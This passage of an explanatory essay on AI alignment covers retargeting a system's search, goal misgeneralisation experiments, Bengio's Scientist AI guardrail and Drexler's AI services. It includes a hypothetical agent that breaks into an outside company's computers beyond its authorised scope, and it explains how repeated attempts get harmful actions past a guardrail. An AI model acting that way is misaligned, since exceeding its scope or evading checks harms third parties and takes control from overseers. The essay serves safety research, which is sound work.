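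This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises for it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that the computing power an AI uses for planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. Direct policies can have this problem too, because training selects strongly for reward and can reinforce behaviour that exploits errors in it. But training can reinforce only the exploits that occur during training, when developers have some chance of noticing them, whereas a system that searches can find new ones after deployment.

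### Retargeting the search

If a system's criterion is in one identifiable place, researchers might be able to replace it. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calling it "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the system's search process and its internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. This would be like changing Ann's criterion from "minutes" to "condition of the parcel" while leaving her map and planning skills unchanged.

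The proposal assumes that the system has internal concepts close to the human ones and a search process that can accept different targets. If both hold, Wentworth thinks retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though someone would still have to pick the right target. He wouldn't rely on it for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that a misaligned system doesn't form before they intervene.

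Rohin Shah doubted that changing a trained system's criterion would work as a way to redirect it, because the system might rate only ten plans, or a million, and most of the work would go into producing them. Suppose a delivery firm's planner has learned to propose ten fast routes and pick the fastest. If the firm changes the criterion to a smooth ride for a wedding cake, the planner will pick the smoothest of ten fast routes, even if a slower route would be smoother.

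Another commenter made a similar point about Stockfish. Its search could pursue any goal, but its rules of thumb and endgame tables are specific to winning. To make it keep as many pawns as possible, programmers would have to replace most of that knowledge, perhaps through a new training process. Wentworth gives the same answer as for general-purpose search, that a planner can reuse many of its rules of thumb and make new ones. Another participant thought that retargeted systems could pursue human values inefficiently but well enough, provided that developers retargeted all the systems that mattered.

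Subgoals are a further problem. A planner that breaks problems into parts runs many searches, each with its own target, and Wentworth wants to change only the outermost one. Shah found this design plausible. But a subgoal that was useful throughout training may have become a fixed habit, and then changing the main target won't remove it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent rewarded for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Nobody has shown that this agent searches, but its behavior illustrates how an agent can keep pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful.

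Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether perfect tools for reading and editing the brain would let someone retarget an adult human. Shah expected that they wouldn't, while Wentworth expected that they would, because people already take on almost any job. He added that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act from habit.

Even if a system scores its options, its criterion may not be a separate part that someone can replace. The Sokoban network, for example, usually picks short routes without storing their lengths, so changing that tendency would mean changing how it extends paths.

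### Wrong goals without a stored objective

A system can learn the wrong goal even if general reasoning doesn't require scoring. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this by behaviour, so it can happen in a system with no internal representation of a goal.

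The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Agents did much better if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

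This agent had a policy that chose its actions and a critic, a second output that estimated the value of each situation. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, and the coin's presence didn't discernibly affect them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An agent following the critic's values would have stopped there or turned back. So an investigator who found the critic and read its values correctly would still have made the wrong prediction. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a learned optimiser, and they didn't test whether their agents contained one.

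*Malign generalization without internal search* uses a thought experiment to show how a system could competently do the wrong thing without containing an objective or comparing possible actions. A lunar lander trains on landing pads that are always red. It learns simple rules, such as firing the left and right thrusters at certain strengths when the red patch is on the left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers skilfully into the crater.

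Evan Hubinger replied that a system probably needs optimisation to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. He also thought that investigators could read a fixed set of rules fairly easily. The post's answer to the worry about capability is that simple outer rules could call on powerful subroutines, including ones that search for routes or proofs. The mistake could then be in the outer rules, and an investigator who examined only the search's objective would miss it.

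Shah and colleagues explain why an agent that competently does the wrong thing can be worse than one that breaks down. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful, but it avoided most of the penalties.

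Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. To look for patterns in what the agents do outside their training, they gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. They then fitted one score per object to each agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore behaved roughly as if they rated objects by a consistent standard. But the scores only describe the agents' behaviour, and nobody has shown that the networks contain them.

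When agents trained on one object and then another, their preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. A developer who trains a system on a better goal may therefore be adding to the old goal instead of replacing it. It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will come to prefer. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, but in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line (89% of 102 cases).

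Correcting a mistake is also harder without a single criterion to change. If a delivery firm decides that careful driving matters more than speed, it can give Ann one new standard, but it has to find every trip on which the fast road and the gentle road differ and give Cora a new rule for each.

### Do systems without search fail less badly?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that systems that search are more likely to fail catastrophically than equally capable systems that work by control. One reason to agree is that a search can arrive at an extreme plan no one has tried, while habits tend to stay close to what training rewarded.

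The author also questions whether simple programs are safer because people can read them. In the 3n + 1 procedure, you halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and reaches 9,232 along the way. The rule is easy to understand, but its behavior is hard to predict without running it. A short search with a simple objective could similarly surprise its developers, while a large network of habits might be easier to predict in the ways that matter. This is an intuition unsupported by an experiment, and the author accepts that both kinds of system could be lethal if capable enough.

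If a system sends a hospital the wrong drug, the patients suffer the same effects whether or not it compared several drugs first. The mechanism matters to developers, though, because they can test only a small sample of situations. According to *Behavior versus structure*, agent structure is dangerous because it determines what the system does on every input, whereas agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not generalise. That is a good reason to study mechanisms, but a system without agent structure can still be unsafe, like the lander in the thought experiment, which reaches the wrong place.

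We can infer little about how an agent chooses its actions, even from alarming behaviour. Suppose an agent in a security test, trying to find out how the test is scored, keeps going until it has broken into an outside company's computers. It has pursued a result well beyond its authorised scope, but we can't tell from its actions whether it compared plans, tried one idea at a time or followed learned habits.

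### Keeping reasoning apart from choosing

Some researchers want to build systems that reason well but leave decisions to people. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, it might answer 70%, but it wouldn't try to make that answer come true.

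Bengio and colleagues suggest several precautions to stop the system from developing goals. The training objective would not depend on how the system's answers affect the world. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, so that an election forecast, for example, wouldn't take account of its own effect on voters. They also say that their training objective has a single best solution, which the system should get closer to with more computing power.

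One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. The agent suggests an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Together, the agent and guardrail score candidate actions, but people choose the risk limits and can inspect them. The guardrail has to withstand repeated attempts, though. If it misses 1% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 200 harmful actions has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

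Scoring is harder to avoid when the system designs experiments. Suppose four theories of a disease are equally likely. Two predict a positive result from experiment A and two predict a negative one, so the result will provide one bit of information. One theory predicts a positive result from experiment B and three predict a negative one, so that result will provide 0.81 bits on average. A system that recommends A because it is more informative has scored two candidate actions against a common criterion. Bengio and colleagues say that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without reinforcement learning agents. That may well be true, but the system would still be scoring candidate experiments.

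The Scientist AI's criterion would at least concern what people learn rather than what state the world should be in. That seems safer, but the most informative experiment might involve infecting healthy people. To rule it out, someone would have to apply a second standard, either by building it into the guardrail or by judging the experiment themselves.

Choosing what to think about raises a similar problem. No system can work out every consequence of every theory, so it has to choose which to pursue. It could go through them in a fixed order, or use a network that has learned to answer directly, but on hard problems it may do better by rating lines of thought by how promising they look. This criterion applies to thoughts, so it poses little danger as long as thinking has no effects outside the system. The danger would grow if the system could also act to get more computing power or easier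 questions.

A system that only answers questions can also learn the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might learn to report the truth, or to report what a human engineer would say. Both policies perform perfectly in training, but they give different answers about code designed to fool the engineer. Accurate labels therefore don't guarantee honest answers to questions that people can't check.

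Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes another separation, dividing the work of one general agent among many AI services that each do a limited task. Together, the services would cover everything a general system could do. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate the loads and a third estimate costs, and engineers would then choose. Any of these services could search through millions of options. The proposal limits risk by giving each service a narrow task and bounded resources, so it would still make sense if reasoning turned out to require scoring.

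The design's weak point is that it relies on engineers to set the tasks, compare the results and decide what to do next. If people are slow or expensive, a company has a reason to build another service to do this work, and that service would look a lot like the general agent the design was meant to avoid.

### Which safety measures depend on the answer

| Measure | Does it depend on scoring? | A weakness |
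|---|---|---|
| Find the criterion and replace it | Yes, and the criterion must be identifiable | Old habits and subgoals may remain |
| Build general systems that don't score options | Yes, it is impossible if scoring is required | They can still learn the wrong goal |
| Watch for dangerous internal states | No | The monitor may miss some |
| Check proposed actions | No | Repeated attempts may find a gap |
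| Restrict access to networks and tools | No | An agent may find a way round |
| Train on varied and difficult cases | No | Some important cases may never come up |

Monitoring can work with a much looser understanding of a system than retargeting needs. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests looking inside a language model for signs that it is simulating a character with undesirable traits. A warning for supervillainy is no cause for concern while the model is writing a superhero comic, but if it appears while the model is helping to plan a disarmament conference, software discards the text and starts again. The monitor must catch nearly every real case, but quite a few false alarms are acceptable. Monitoring doesn't require knowing whether the model compared several plans, as long as the traits leave a recognisable trace.

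Better training can also reduce goal misgeneralisation, even when the mechanism is unknown. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, a policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward on average, so training that accepts any policy within 1% of the best may accept this one.

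Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to keep choosing the mazes where the policy has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the training program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum also comes within that margin of the best result on any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it.

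The guarantee covers only situations that developers can generate in training, and it assumes that the reward is correct even in rare situations. A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but it is much harder to check whether a medical study or a company's strategy was what people really wanted.
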